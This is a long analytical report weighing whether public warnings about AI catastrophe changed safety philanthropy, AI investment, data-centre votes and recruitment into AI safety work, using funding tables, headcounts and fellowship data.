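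By Manifund's figures, Coefficient gave $409 million of the $566 million in philanthropic funding for AI safety in 2025, or 72%. Its expected $1 billion in 2026 would be 54% of the total. Its share would fall because other funders' giving would grow faster, though much of that increase has been promised but not yet given.

Manifund estimates that the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, accounts for $250 million of the 2026 total. The foundation said in June that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for "AI resilience", but by November it had not published a list of them. Without the foundation, Coefficient's share in 2026 would be 62%. The $200 million figure for Longview comes from a target in hiring materials that Longview has since taken down.

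Forecasts of giving have been both too high and too low. A reader who commented on the *Overview* projected that in 2024 Open Philanthropy would give $80 million and the Future of Life Institute, which had received a very large cryptocurrency donation, would give $30 million. The later count found $63.6 million and about $5 million respectively. In 2026, the Survival and Flourishing Fund expected to distribute between $14 million and $28 million in its main round, which came to $63.64 million. Some of its awards are matching pledges, which an organisation receives only if it raises money elsewhere.

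Double counting matters less at this level. Coefficient funds BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that also makes small grants, and several older funds have put money into Lightcone Commons, a new shared grant round. But removing BlueDot, Lightcone Commons, Manifund and the Transformative AI Fund from the 2026 total would raise Coefficient's share only from 54% to 56%. The mistake is more serious when someone adds research groups' income to their funders' grants. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists Coefficient, SFF and the science funder Schmidt Sciences among FAR.AI's funders, and all three are already in Manifund's table.

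With so much money coming from one organisation, the total for the whole field rises and falls with that organisation's assets, staffing and opinions.

### The collapse of FTX

For most of 2022, the field had a second very large donor. Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, set up the Future Fund in February, and by August it had granted about $32 million to AI safety, according to the *Overview*. FTX went bankrupt in November. Some organisations never received money they had planned on, and others had to return money they had been given.

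The loss of expected funding was much greater. Open Philanthropy had predicted that the Future Fund would eventually give tens of billions of dollars to reduce catastrophic risks, and Berger wrote that the fund's collapse cut the estimate of future funding for such work by more than half. Open Philanthropy's assets also fell by about half during 2022. Much of this came from a drop in the shares of Meta, which Open Philanthropy's main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, co-founded.

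These losses came months before the best-known warnings, so a simple before-and-after comparison is useless. A commenter on *Historical EA funding data* (2025) calculated that giving to reduce extinction risk and improve the long-term future was 13% lower in 2024 than in 2022. The disappearance of a major donor is a far better explanation for that drop than the warnings of 2023 driving donors away.

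FTX's collapse also gave Open Philanthropy a reason to spend more. Where it lacks better data, it assumes that the good done in a field grows with the logarithm of the money available, F. In symbols,

V(F) = k log F, so the value of one more dollar is k/F.

If total funding halves, each additional dollar does twice as much good. Open Philanthropy began reviewing its priorities at the end of 2022, before the pause letter, and decided to try to roughly double its spending on catastrophic risks over the next few years. The loss of FTX's funding was one of its main reasons, and it would have been a reason even if nobody had signed a public letter in 2023.

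### Coefficient's reasons for giving more

The surge of public interest in AI was a factor in that decision. Berger thought it had made the risks a less neglected topic, which Open Philanthropy treats as a reason against funding, but he still saw "little other philanthropic funding". More importantly, he thought grants could now achieve more. Governments were drafting laws, holding summits and setting up safety institutes, and politicians were willing to consider ideas they would previously have ignored.

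This is the most direct evidence from the period that publicity helped to attract money. But Berger did not separate the effect of the warnings from that of ChatGPT's arrival, which he credited with capturing public attention, and he said that rapid advances had changed his own view of AI's importance. Open Philanthropy had also funded the Center for AI Safety, the organisation behind the 2023 extinction statement, so Berger counted the statement among its grantees' achievements. If the statement helped to persuade Open Philanthropy, the funder was partly responding to publicity it had helped to pay for.

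Funding was slow to follow. In 2023, Open Philanthropy mainly expanded its hiring. In *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, Berger (2025) admitted that its spending on technical safety, roughly $50 million in 2024, had been too slow. He blamed difficulty in hiring senior people and disappointment with the results of earlier grants. He also thought the organisation had been slow to see that more capable models were making safety research more productive. Researchers could now test some predicted dangers and try remedies on real systems, instead of arguing about hypothetical ones.

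With such a delay, the warnings could still have affected funding in 2025, because staff hired in the excitement of 2023 may have given away much of that year's money. However, the reasons Coefficient gave for the 2025 increase were about progress in AI. In its March 2026 letter, Berger wrote that technical safety grants had more than tripled, to $157 million, after his staff, seeing that better AI had made experiments easier, called for research proposals. He had initially been sceptical of this work, and he cited measurements of how long a software task AI could complete, as well as the accuracy of colleagues who had expected rapid progress.

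That letter also warned that AI giving might not increase dramatically in 2026. Six months later, Coefficient was on track to commit over $1 billion, and in August alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. In the September post, the head of its AI and biosecurity grants wrote that "many experts have updated" towards thinking that transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to remake society, might arrive within a few years. The writer also expected it sooner than before, largely because of progress in AI, the rise of coding agents, leading companies' revenue and daily use of the technology. Coefficient also expected a wave of new donors and wanted organisations to grow in time to use their money well.

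The experts had changed their forecasts of when powerful AI would arrive, and it is unclear whether that change counts as an effect of public warnings. Coefficient had funded work on AI risk since 2015, and in 2016 its co-founder Holden Karnofsky had already given transformative AI at least a 10% chance of arriving within twenty years. A funder who already expects danger has a strong reason to hurry on learning that it is closer, even if the experts say nothing about catastrophe.

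Coefficient also hardly needed open letters to learn what experts thought, because it funds Epoch AI, a group that tracks AI progress, and many other researchers in the field. If the experts had shared their new forecasts only with colleagues, Coefficient would very probably have heard about them, and most of the grants would probably have gone ahead. The experts' views are therefore better evidence that AI progress influenced the grants than that public warnings did. An expert's public statement might have reassured a hesitant staff member or donor, but the post includes no such case.

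The post may still understate the role of publicity. A grant-maker would rather say it followed the evidence than the headlines, and the post was also an advertisement for staff and for founders of new organisations. The sudden rise between March and September coincided with both the third surge of warnings and rapid progress in AI.

Changes inside Coefficient explain part of the increase. It shortened its investigations and let a typical grant go ahead once one person besides the investigator had approved it. It approved $10 million for an institute led by the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman twelve days after their first conversation. Some of the new grants also cover several years. Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that might be untrustworthy, will get more than $70 million over two years, and Epoch AI will get $68 million over three. Under the Centre for Effective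 Altruism's 2017 method, much of this money would count towards 2027 and later.

### Old donors and new ones

Manifund's bulletin, first published in mid-2026, remarked that most of the large funders had been in the field for a long time. Apart from the OpenAI Foundation's money, AI's growing prominence had not yet brought in much from newly convinced donors. This counts somewhat against the investment claim, at least the version that says mass publicity leads people to give money.

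SFF's record year supports the compiler's view. Its total rose from $35 million in 2025 to $64 million in 2026, but Tallinn contributed $34.1 million to the main round, almost the same as the $34.3 million SFF recommended the year before. The increase came from Moskovitz, who joined as a second funder with $29 million and has funded AI safety through Open Philanthropy for a decade.

Several donors who arrived or expanded later in the year are more likely to have been persuaded by the warnings. The November edition includes Astralis, a British and Swedish foundation that pools money from more than a dozen donors and takes none from the major AI companies. It planned to reach about $100 million in 2026. In September, the German technology investor Jan Beckers committed €50 million over three to seven years. The foundation that will distribute the money, which Beckers co-founded in 2023, had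 already made grants, so the pledge is a large expansion by an existing donor. The 2023 founding is consistent with the warnings having persuaded him, but ChatGPT could explain the timing equally well.

Companies have also pledged support. Mercor, which runs a platform for hiring experts, promised $5 million for safety research. Nvidia committed computing power, which it valued at $250 million over five years, to British research on the safety and security of AI agents. Manifund's table excludes both pledges. A company that sells to AI developers has commercial reasons to want AI agents that customers trust, whatever it thinks about the risk of extinction.

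A generous upper limit for giving prompted by public warnings is $350 million, about 19% of expected giving in 2026. This assumes that the warnings persuaded every donor behind Astralis, Beckers, Longview and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, a multi-donor fund that began in 2023. The true share is probably much lower, because $200 million of that sum comes from Longview, which has been advising donors since 2018. Coefficient, SFF and Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit founded in 2019, are together expected to give about 63% of the 2026 total.

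The OpenAI Foundation should not be counted among the funders persuaded by public warnings to support AI safety. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, runs its AI resilience programme and would have known about AI risk without press coverage. The foundation's wealth comes from OpenAI's success. Its programme also covers cybersecurity, biological threats and the effects of AI on young people, so not all of its $250 million would go to AI safety under a narrower definition.

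*We're building grantmaking.ai*, a 2026 announcement of a new funding database, predicts that billions of dollars will go to AI safety, partly from employees of AI laboratories who have grown rich because AI advanced. AI progress therefore confounds the relationship between public talk of catastrophe and funding, since it gives donors both a reason to worry and the money to act on it.

Even so, the investment claim is fairly strong for the few donors who were persuaded by about 2015, because they later had far more to give. The evidence suggests that the mass publicity from 2023 onward had a modest direct effect on donors and perhaps a larger indirect one, by changing politics in ways that made grants look more useful.

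### Compared with the cost of building AI

Even after this growth, philanthropic funding for AI safety is much smaller than investment in AI development. The *Overview*, last updated in January 2025, reports that Microsoft agreed in 2023 to invest $10 billion in OpenAI. The philanthropic money expected for AI safety in 2026, the field's highest annual total, is less than a fifth of that investment. The *Overview* also reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had already raised more than $18 billion between them, about ten times the 2026 safety total.

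The philanthropic total omits the AI companies' own safety teams, which the *Overview* estimated to cost about $32 million a year at four companies (range $19 million to $54 million). The companies were much smaller then than in 2026. But adding even the top of the range to the $111.2 million of grants for 2024 gives about $165 million, less than 2% of Microsoft's investment.

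## Whether warnings have reduced AI research and investment

The claim that warnings could hold back AI research is almost as old as the first surge of warnings. Musk compared AI with nuclear weapons in August 2014. Four months later, Oren Etzioni, the computer scientist who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Seattle, replied that expecting AI to act for its own purposes was like expecting a calculator to start making its own calculations. If "unjustified fears lead us to constrain AI", he wrote, society could lose advances that would save lives. The University of Washington's *It's Time to Intelligently Discuss Artificial Intelligence* (2014) reprinted the passage.

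The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, argued that panic could hold AI back by discouraging "more robust public and private investment" (ITIF, 2016). It made the argument when announcing that "alarmists touting an artificial intelligence apocalypse" had won its annual "Luddite Award" for 2015, with 27% of a public vote. Its president, Robert Atkinson, said that doomsday scenarios spook policymakers and the public. He also conceded that hardly anyone invested as much in AI as Musk, one of the alarmists.

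Etzioni and ITIF both assumed that the fears were unfounded. In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, published in MIT Technology Review, Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell objected that Etzioni had polled researchers about when human-level AI would arrive but had not addressed Bostrom's reasons for thinking it dangerous. If Bostrom is right, slower research might be a benefit rather than "damage", but whether the warnings slowed research is a separate question.

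Later critics said the warnings might also scare students and legislators. Andrew Ng, who teaches some of the most popular online courses on AI, wrote in The Batch's *Exaggerated Fear of AI Is Causing Real Harm* that high school students had heard AI might lead to extinction and "don't want to be a part of that". He also feared that governments would require licences for large models, which some big companies might welcome because it would burden their open-source rivals. In a statement to the US Senate, Ng proposed regulating applications instead, with stricter rules for those that reach more people. In Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026), Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's AI chief, called extinction fears "extremely destructive" and said a small proportion of high school students were depressed because of them.

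Jensen Huang of Nvidia objects more to the tone of the warnings. "Warning is good, scaring is less good," he said in March 2026, as reported in Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia's Huang Urges Tech Leaders to Avoid AI Fearmongering* (2026).

Between them, these critics suggest that warnings could reduce investment, grants, recruitment and public support for AI research, and could lead to legal restrictions on it. Researchers could also lose credibility if the predicted disaster doesn't happen.

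### Investment

Private investment in AI rose 127.5% in 2025 to $344.7 billion, according to The AI Track's *Stanford AI Index 2026 Finds Faster AI Progress*, a summary of Stanford University's annual report on the field. Corporate investment, which also includes mergers and public offerings, reached $581.7 billion. Oninvest's *Who will be out of work* reports from the same index that corporate investment has grown about 40-fold since 2013, or roughly 36% a year for twelve years. That period covers all of the first two surges of warnings and the start of the third.

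The warnings did not make investment fall. But ITIF's phrase "more robust" could also mean that investment would have grown faster without them. Little can be concluded from the totals, as the table shows under the assumption that the warnings had no effect in 2024 and changed private investment only in 2025.

| Assumed effect of warnings on 2025 investment | Investment without the warnings ($ billion) | Growth from 2024 without the warnings |
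|---|---|---|
| None | 345 | 128% |
| Cut it by 5% | 363 | 139% |
| Cut it by 10% | 383 | 153% |
| Cut it by half | 689 | 355% |
| Raised it by 10% | 313 | 107% |

If warnings had cut investment by 10%, AI would have lost about $38 billion, some twenty times what the main funders of AI safety expect to give in 2026. A loss of that size wouldn't show in the totals, because nobody knows whether investment would have grown by 128% or 153% without the warnings. A cut of half is much harder to believe, partly because the industry would have struggled to use the extra money. TSMC alone makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), so much of another $345 billion might have gone into higher prices.

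Comparing the United States with China is not much more informative, because the two countries differ in too many ways. American companies received $285.9 billion in private AI investment in 2025 and Chinese companies $12.4 billion, although the best-known warnings came from the United States and Britain. Stanford HAI cautions that the private figures understate Chinese spending, because government funds put an estimated $184 billion into Chinese AI firms between 2000 and 2023.

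Private totals also don't include public research grants, the other half of ITIF's prediction. A boom in company spending could easily hide the fact that a university group lost its funding because an official had come to see AI as sinister. However, neither ITIF nor any of the later critics names a grant lost this way, even though a decade has passed since the prediction.

A smaller effect on investment might be a change in who invests. *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (Shen, 2026) cites research finding that institutions subject to social norms hold fewer shares in alcohol, tobacco and gambling companies, and that those shares earn higher returns. If talk of catastrophe had made AI disreputable in the same way, pension funds and universities would hold fewer AI shares, and AI companies would have to offer other investors a higher return.

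Shen's own study comes fairly close to testing this. It uses 7,787 *Wall Street Journal* articles on AI and risk. Such articles rose from 0.31% of the newspaper's output in 2016 to 7.70% in 2025. Shen used software to sort the articles into topics and matched the topics to types of risk. Shen then measured how each American share moved when coverage of one type was unexpectedly heavy, and whether the most sensitive shares earned different returns from the rest.

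Only the type of coverage labelled misinformation had a reliable effect. Shares that did well when this coverage was heavy earned about half a percentage point a month more than shares that did badly, after adjustment for other known influences on returns. The label is misleading, because the peaks in this coverage were mostly stories about AI policy, such as the passage of the EU's AI Act. Shen interprets the coverage as a sign of clearer rules, and the higher returns as what investors want for holding shares that suffer when the rules are unclear. If so, investors dislike uncertainty about the law more than the law itself. But Shen arrived at this interpretation after seeing the results.

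The study did not test the effect of news about catastrophe. It had a category for the safety and failures of AI systems, but the sorting produced no usable series for it. Share returns are also an indirect measure of investment, since a company can keep investing while its shares lag. So the claim that warnings have reduced investment has not yet been well tested.

### Students and researchers

The evidence that warnings deter students is anecdotal. Ng's students are an odd sample of deterred students, because they were taking courses at the time, designed by a company that his own venture fund backs. Neither Ng nor LeCun gives a number, and LeCun was as concerned about teenagers' mental health as about their choice of career. He advises students to go to university and study physics or electrical engineering.

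Enrolment figures could help if they separated AI from the rest of computing. Students who fear unemployment have reason to avoid programming in general, while students who fear contributing to extinction have reason to avoid AI but not other computing work. A fall in enrolment in AI courses alone, beginning in 2023, would therefore be decent evidence for Ng's claim. A fall across all of computing would be better explained by the job forecasts, and Huang's complaint about future software engineers is about this broader kind of fall.

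Even a fall in enrollment in AI courses would need careful interpretation, because the students who left might be the most conscientious ones. AI companies would then lose few workers but many of the people most likely to object to a reckless project. Other students may enter the field because the warnings convinced them that it matters.

AI output has not obviously fallen for lack of people. Stanford HAI counts 5.6 million open-source AI projects on the code-sharing site GitHub, and uploads to Hugging Face have tripled since 2023. One person can upload hundreds of models, so these figures are a poor measure of the number of researchers. They do suggest that open-source development has continued through the period when Ng feared for it, though his fear depended on licensing laws passing.

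Some experienced researchers have left because of the danger. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years of research there and at OpenAI, and wrote that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him (Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development*). Coxon's departure is a tiny loss of talent for capabilities research, but he had watched the work from inside two companies and did not need public warnings to become alarmed.

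### Restrictions and credibility

Critics in 2026 have worried about government control as well as lost money. The Internet Governance Project, a research group at Georgia Tech, argues that warnings from AI companies encourage American officials to treat AI as a weapon. It compares this with the 1970s, when the government classified encryption as a weapon and then spent decades trying to keep strong encryption from civilians. Its main example is a June 2026 executive order under which developers can give federal agencies up to 30 days to review the most capable models before wider release.

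The order is weak evidence that warnings have done damage, because its scheme is voluntary and delays releases more than research. The group's article also criticises Anthropic's call for an option to pause AI development, but that call appeared two days after the order and so cannot have caused it. Earlier warnings might have contributed, but officials also had a more immediate reason to act, because AI models had become good at finding security flaws in software, which the group accepts is a real risk. A large part of the dispute over SB 1047, a California bill, was about whether state laws would have burdened researchers more.

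The same article makes the argument about credibility, noting that "humans are still around" three years after the 2023 letter called for a pause. The letter did not predict extinction by 2026, so this counts only against people who did. Coxon's warning is easier to check, since he wrote that people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

Sceptics also made claims that are now out of date. In 2014 Etzioni pointed out that no program could pass a science test for fourth-graders. Two years later, in Scientific American's *AI Is Not out to Get Us*, he described a $50,000 contest in which more than 780 teams tried to build software that could take an eighth-grade science test, and none scored above 60%. Current models find such tests easy. Failed forecasts by AI's critics and defenders may have hurt the field's credibility, but they do not seem to have deterred investors.

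### Data centres

Public hostility has had clearer results. On 3 November 2026, American voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures to restrict data centre construction, according to a CNBC count quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). They voted against data centres in 40 of the 41 (Stanciuc, *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*, 2026). AI companies need these buildings, so the votes are a real obstacle to investment, even if developers can move some projects to other towns.

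The reasons data centre opponents gave had little to do with catastrophe. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) lists energy bills, land use and local control. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) describes anger over utility costs and pollution, and a campaign that Black environmental organisers had been running for years.

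In Texas the issue was partly tax. James Talarico, who won a Senate seat there, had called for an end to the state's sales tax exemption for data centres. The exemption may cost the state $3.3 billion, according to *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026). An organiser in El Paso told Ruddock that rural voters had noticed "the same people who are closing our schools" giving billions to data centres.

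People can hold any of these views without having an opinion about superintelligence. Stanford HAI puts the power capacity of AI data centres at 29.6 gigawatts, about as much as New York state uses at peak demand. People would probably also object to an aluminium smelter that could raise their electricity bills.

Warnings could still have added some votes by making people think worse of AI in general. In an experiment reported in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026), 97 Americans read excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks and other major harms from AI. Afterwards they took a less favourable view of AI's effect on society and had less confidence in safety testing.

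On the question about society, the results were about 147,000 times more likely if opinions had changed than if they had not. That ratio measures the strength of the evidence that opinions changed, not how much they changed. The researchers compared these readers only with their own earlier answers, and questioned them immediately after the reading. The questions on safety testing also differed before and after, which could explain some of the shift on that topic. To affect a data centre, the change in opinion would have to last until polling day and then decide a close vote, and voters worried about their bills may have opposed the data centre anyway.

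### Warnings as advertising

The claim that warnings act as advertising implies that they bring money to AI rather than reduce investment. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, argues that people who believe AI can wipe out civilisation will also believe it can answer their email. Serazio, who studies media at Boston College, accepts that people like Coxon may be sincere but thinks their warnings still help sell the product. When he wrote, OpenAI and Anthropic were both considering stock market listings at around a trillion dollars, and a company valued that highly needs investors to believe in something extraordinary.

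Ng, a critic of the warnings, has said that talk of wiping out humanity makes companies "look more powerful", according to boldstart's *Andrew Ng warns AI hype is distorting its true value*. LeCun, another critic, tells people to ignore chief executives, who he says have a "vested interest" in making their products seem powerful. Ng and LeCun therefore believe that the warnings both repel students and impress customers. Both effects are possible, but if both occur, the warnings have not necessarily set AI back overall.

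Serazio points out that hundreds of billions of dollars in investment came after the 2023 letter. This argument has the same weakness as ITIF's, because AI was improving and companies were selling more of it, which could also explain the investment. As the last row of the table shows, if warnings had raised investment by 10%, the effect would be just as hard to see in the totals as if they had cut it.

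The experiment by Hou and colleagues is a rough test of whether warnings advertise AI's power to ordinary readers. If they do, people who read them should become more convinced that AI can do the work of doctors, teachers and other experts. The results on a combined measure of such beliefs were seven times more likely if the beliefs had not changed than if they had, which counts somewhat against the advertising claim. However, the measure included both questions about whether AI would match human doctors and teachers and questions about whether people would prefer it to them. A frightened reader might well think AI more capable but want it less, and the two changes would cancel out. The results on the separate questions were inconclusive.

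When companies pay to persuade voters and consumers, they seem to choose reassuring messages. Silicon Valley firms put more than $100 million into political groups that promote AI ahead of the 2026 midterm elections, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited in Gizmodo's *Jensen Huang Is Begging You to Stop Being So Negative About AI*. Serazio studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes such as efficiency and empowerment for entrepreneurs. Gizmodo's writer nonetheless has "zero doubt" that the industry uses large-scale risks as marketing. Investors might respond differently from consumers. The best evidence of that would be a memo from the time in which an investor gave a warning as a reason to buy, but Serazio does not cite one.

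There is better evidence that warnings motivated founders than that they motivated investors. Fear of AI contributed to the founding of OpenAI, and opposition to that fear seems to have led to research funding too. According to Scientific American, Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen set up the Allen Institute in 2014 to focus on AI's benefits and to counter claims that it could threaten humanity. Allen might have funded AI research anyway, but if that account of his motives is right, the warnings helped create the institute that employed Etzioni, one of the first critics of those warnings.

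## Recruitment into AI safety work

Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun worry that warnings of AI catastrophe drive young people away from AI. The investment claim implies that the same warnings lead other people to work on AI safety. The field has grown, though nobody knows exactly how much, and many recruits had reasons for joining that predate the warnings of 2023.

### Two counts

Stephen McAleese has twice estimated how many people work in AI safety. *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022) found about 400 full-time equivalents, 300 in technical research and 100 in policy and other work. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) found about 1,100, with 600 in technical work and 500 in other roles. It estimated that technical staff had grown by 21% a year.

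For the second count, McAleese listed organisations, looked at their staff pages, LinkedIn profiles and publications, and made "an intuitive guess" at the size of each. The first count gave wide ranges, putting the field at between 140 and 761 people in 2022.

The founding dates of the organisations on both lists show where the extra people came from. The 2025 figures for the named policy groups add up to 489 full-time-equivalent staff, slightly below McAleese's rounded total.

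| Where people worked | Technical, 2022 | Technical, 2025 | Policy and other, 2022 | Policy and other, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups on the 2022 list | 197 | 223 | 76 | 166 |
| Groups founded by 2022 but not on that list | – | 143 | – | 128 |
| Groups begun in 2023 or later | – | 238 | – | 195 |
| Independent and other researchers | 80 | – | 10 | – |
| Total | 277 | 604 | 86 | 489 |

The technical groups on McAleese's 2022 list grew by only 13% in three years, and some closed, including Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute. Most of the overall increase came from new groups and from older ones that the list had missed.

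The definition of AI safety also seems to have widened on the policy side. In 2022, McAleese defined it as work to reduce existential risk and excluded problems such as AI bias. The 2025 list includes the AI Now Institute and the Ada Lovelace Institute, with 15 FTEs each, although both existed in 2022 and are better known for work on present harms. Some of the growth is real, however. Government bodies set up since 2023 in Britain, the United States and the European Union account for 85 of the 195 FTEs at new policy groups. The number of Google Scholar profiles tagged "AI governance" also rose from 45 to over 300, although academics can easily add the tag themselves.

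The 21% growth rate is less reliable than the totals. McAleese's 2025 model assigns every organisation its present size in each year since its founding. Google DeepMind is listed with 30 safety researchers, so the model counts 30 there in 2010, the year the company began. This overstates the field's past size and understates its growth. A reader who was in the field in 2015 remembered at most 30 people where the model showed about 50, and McAleese agreed that the model's figure was too high. Comparing the 300 technical staff of 2022 with the 604 of 2025 gives growth of 26% a year.

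A worse flaw for studying 2023 is that the model counts all 40 of Anthropic's safety researchers under 2021, including any who joined after reading the extinction statement. The model therefore can't show whether organisations founded before the warnings hired more people after them.

The count is probably too low for the large AI companies. It includes only 90 technical FTEs at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta combined, because McAleese looked for full-time safety teams. One commenter thought DeepMind's team alone had more than 40 people. Another noticed that McAleese's estimates for past years had gone up, possibly because some researchers were discovered late, and suggested that the true total for 2025 might be 50% to 100% higher.

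Nobody seems to have published a comparable count for 2026, but there are partial signs of growth. LinkedIn's chief executive said that job postings related to AI safety had risen 91% in twelve months, according to InternetUA's *Компанії різко нарощують найм фахівців із безпеки ШІ* (2026). But LinkedIn's category is very broad: the article's examples include specialists in child safety policy. METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, grew only from 31 staff in McAleese's count to 35 a year later, in August 2026, despite alarming headlines and plentiful grants during that year.

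### The forecast of 484

The first count also produced a forecast, which allows a rough version of the interrupted time series described earlier. McAleese assumed that each technical group had grown steadily from nothing since its founding, added the groups together and fitted a curve that rose 28% a year. Extended to 2025, the curve predicts 484 technical FTEs, 120 fewer than the 2025 count of 604.

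The 120 extra people may reflect a more complete list rather than the combined effect of ChatGPT and the public warnings of 2023, which both came after McAleese's forecast. The later list includes 143 FTEs at groups that existed by 2022 but that McAleese had not listed then. Without them, the 2025 total would be 461, which is below the forecast.

Removing all 143 people goes too far, because some of them surely joined after 2022. The 2022 model also included 50 researchers who posted on the Alignment Forum, a website for technical work on AI safety, while the 2025 list has almost no independent researchers. If there are still 50 independent researchers, the adjusted total is 511, which is 27 above the forecast. Most of these numbers are guesses, so a difference of 27 could easily be an error.

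Even if the gap of 120 were reliable, it would not isolate the effect of the warnings, because ChatGPT's release and growth in the grants that pay for many of these jobs came in the same period. The collapse of FTX had the opposite effect, reducing the gap. The forecast also already reflects the first surge of warnings, because some of the people counted in the trend had entered the field through Bostrom's book or the 2015 grants. At most, the comparison could measure what 2023 added to a field that earlier warnings had already helped to create.

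Founding dates can also mislead. McAleese lists METR as founded in 2023, which places it among the new technical groups, as the second-largest. But its founder, Beth Barnes, left OpenAI in 2022 to start it, according to a Business Insider interview reported in 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026). If that date is right, the letters of spring 2023 could not have influenced her decision, though they may have helped her hire.

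### What people say brought them in

The other way to look for an effect is to ask people why they joined. Coefficient Giving has done so. Over 60% of several hundred people in the field named a specific fieldbuilding project, such as a course or fellowship, as one of the most important factors in choosing their path, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding*. (80,000 Hours is a nonprofit that gives careers advice.)

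This is the best available evidence on motives, and it suggests that organised recruitment mattered more than headlines. But Coefficient had an interest in the result. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026), by a member of its staff, describes two surveys, in 2020 and 2023, each of a few hundred people at most. One aim was to evaluate grants that Coefficient's own team had made. The 2020 survey was by invitation, and most invitations went to people whom Open Philanthropy (Coefficient's name at the time) or its advisers already knew. People in a funder's network are more likely than others to have passed through a project it supported. Someone who read a newspaper article, took a degree in machine learning and applied to DeepMind would probably not have been invited.

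The surveys' dates are an even bigger problem. The first took place more than two years before the 2023 warnings. The second took place in 2023, when most people who had just decided to change career would still have been studying or applying. Both surveys therefore provide little evidence about recruits who responded to the second or third surge.

The answers are also consistent with both courses and public warnings playing a part. A newspaper story might worry a student, and a course might then teach the student what to do about it. The student could truthfully name the course as the most important factor. 80,000 Hours similarly says that fieldbuilders are not starting from scratch, because many people are already worried about AI. It credits part of the field's growth to interest in large language models, but doubts that AI safety would have grown nearly as much without fieldbuilding.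 That judgement is plausible, though 80,000 Hours does fieldbuilding itself.

A survey of 70 people asked more directly about arguments for AI risk, or "what converted you", as its organisers put it. The organisers mentioned the survey in a comment on *Analysis of AI safety surveys for field-building insights* and offered to share the results privately. Published results from a similar survey of people who joined the field after 2023 would be more useful than another headcount.

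### More applicants than places

The route from course to fellowship to job in AI safety was in place before the 2023 warnings. MATS, a fellowship in which aspiring AI safety researchers work with an experienced mentor, began with a pilot in December 2021. The pilot had about five people, nominated from a reading course that later became BlueDot Impact. By the summer of 2022, MATS had 31 fellows and 7 mentors, according to its *Summer 2022*. Its *Summer 2026* describes that summer's planned programme, with 120 fellows and 100 mentors, as its largest to date.

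Applications have grown faster than jobs. Ryan Kidd, co-director of MATS, said in January 2026 that applications to MATS were rising by 40% to 70% a year. He put annual growth at about 370% for applications to BlueDot and about 25% for the field itself (The Cognitive Revolution, *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*). Kidd thought BlueDot's growth was probably due to its advertising. Average growth rates don't show whether applications jumped in the spring of 2023, and MATS has not published applicant numbers from before that year alongside its recent ones.

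MATS received 2,203 applications for its summer 2026 programme and made 126 offers, about one for every 17 applicants, according to its *How many applicants made it to each stage?*. If public warnings had prompted another 500 people to apply, MATS would still have had about 120 places. The larger pool might have produced slightly better fellows, but MATS would have rejected most of the extra applicants.

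Pranjal Garg had spent several months applying for short-term AI safety research jobs, mostly without success. Garg had been reading project descriptions, and used them in *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* (2026) to analyse what four fellowships were training people to do.

Employers meanwhile complain that they can't find people. Kidd reported that hiring managers have money and open positions but say that most candidates are "not at our bar". At a fast-growing organisation, he said, each new person takes up a manager's time, so employers want recruits who will soon be able to lead others. METR advertised salaries of up to $503,000, but Barnes told Business Insider that a shortage of talent, rather than money, was holding it back.

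A warning that persuades ten experienced scientists to change fields may add more researchers than one that frightens a thousand students. The 2015 letter was aimed at experienced scientists, and it drew senior academics into applying for safety grants. The 2023 statements reached far more people, but a worried undergraduate needs years to become someone who can manage a research team, so some of the statements' effect on staffing may not have appeared yet.

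Pay could explain some of the interest. Kidd said safety staff at the leading AI companies earn as much as their colleagues, and guessed that even a junior engineer might make around $350,000. Nonprofits generally pay less, but talented programmers can now find safety work attractive even if they aren't worried about extinction.

Progress in AI created some of the jobs directly. Kidd said safety research "really kicked into gear" after ChatGPT, though not only because of it. Researchers could not do useful experiments on AI systems debating each other, for example, until the systems were good enough to debate. Coefficient gave much the same reason for increasing its technical grants.

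MATS appears to be good at placing the people it accepts. Kidd said 80% of its 446 past fellows had found permanent work in AI safety, including independent research on grants. Many might have found such work without MATS. When MATS asked the 63 fellows of its winter 2023–24 programme what they would otherwise have been doing, the answers included independent research.

In a later survey with 123 respondents, MATS asked alumni how the programme had helped them. They most often named better research skills (32 people), a stronger CV (30) and professional connections (24). The respondents were volunteers and probably more successful than average. Their answers explain how people who already want to work on AI safety get jobs, but not why they want to.

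### OpenAI's Superalignment team

In July 2023, five weeks after the extinction statement, OpenAI announced a team that would try to work out within four years how to control superintelligence. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, appealed to machine learning researchers who had never worked on safety to join them. OpenAI also warned in the announcement that superintelligence could lead to human extinction.

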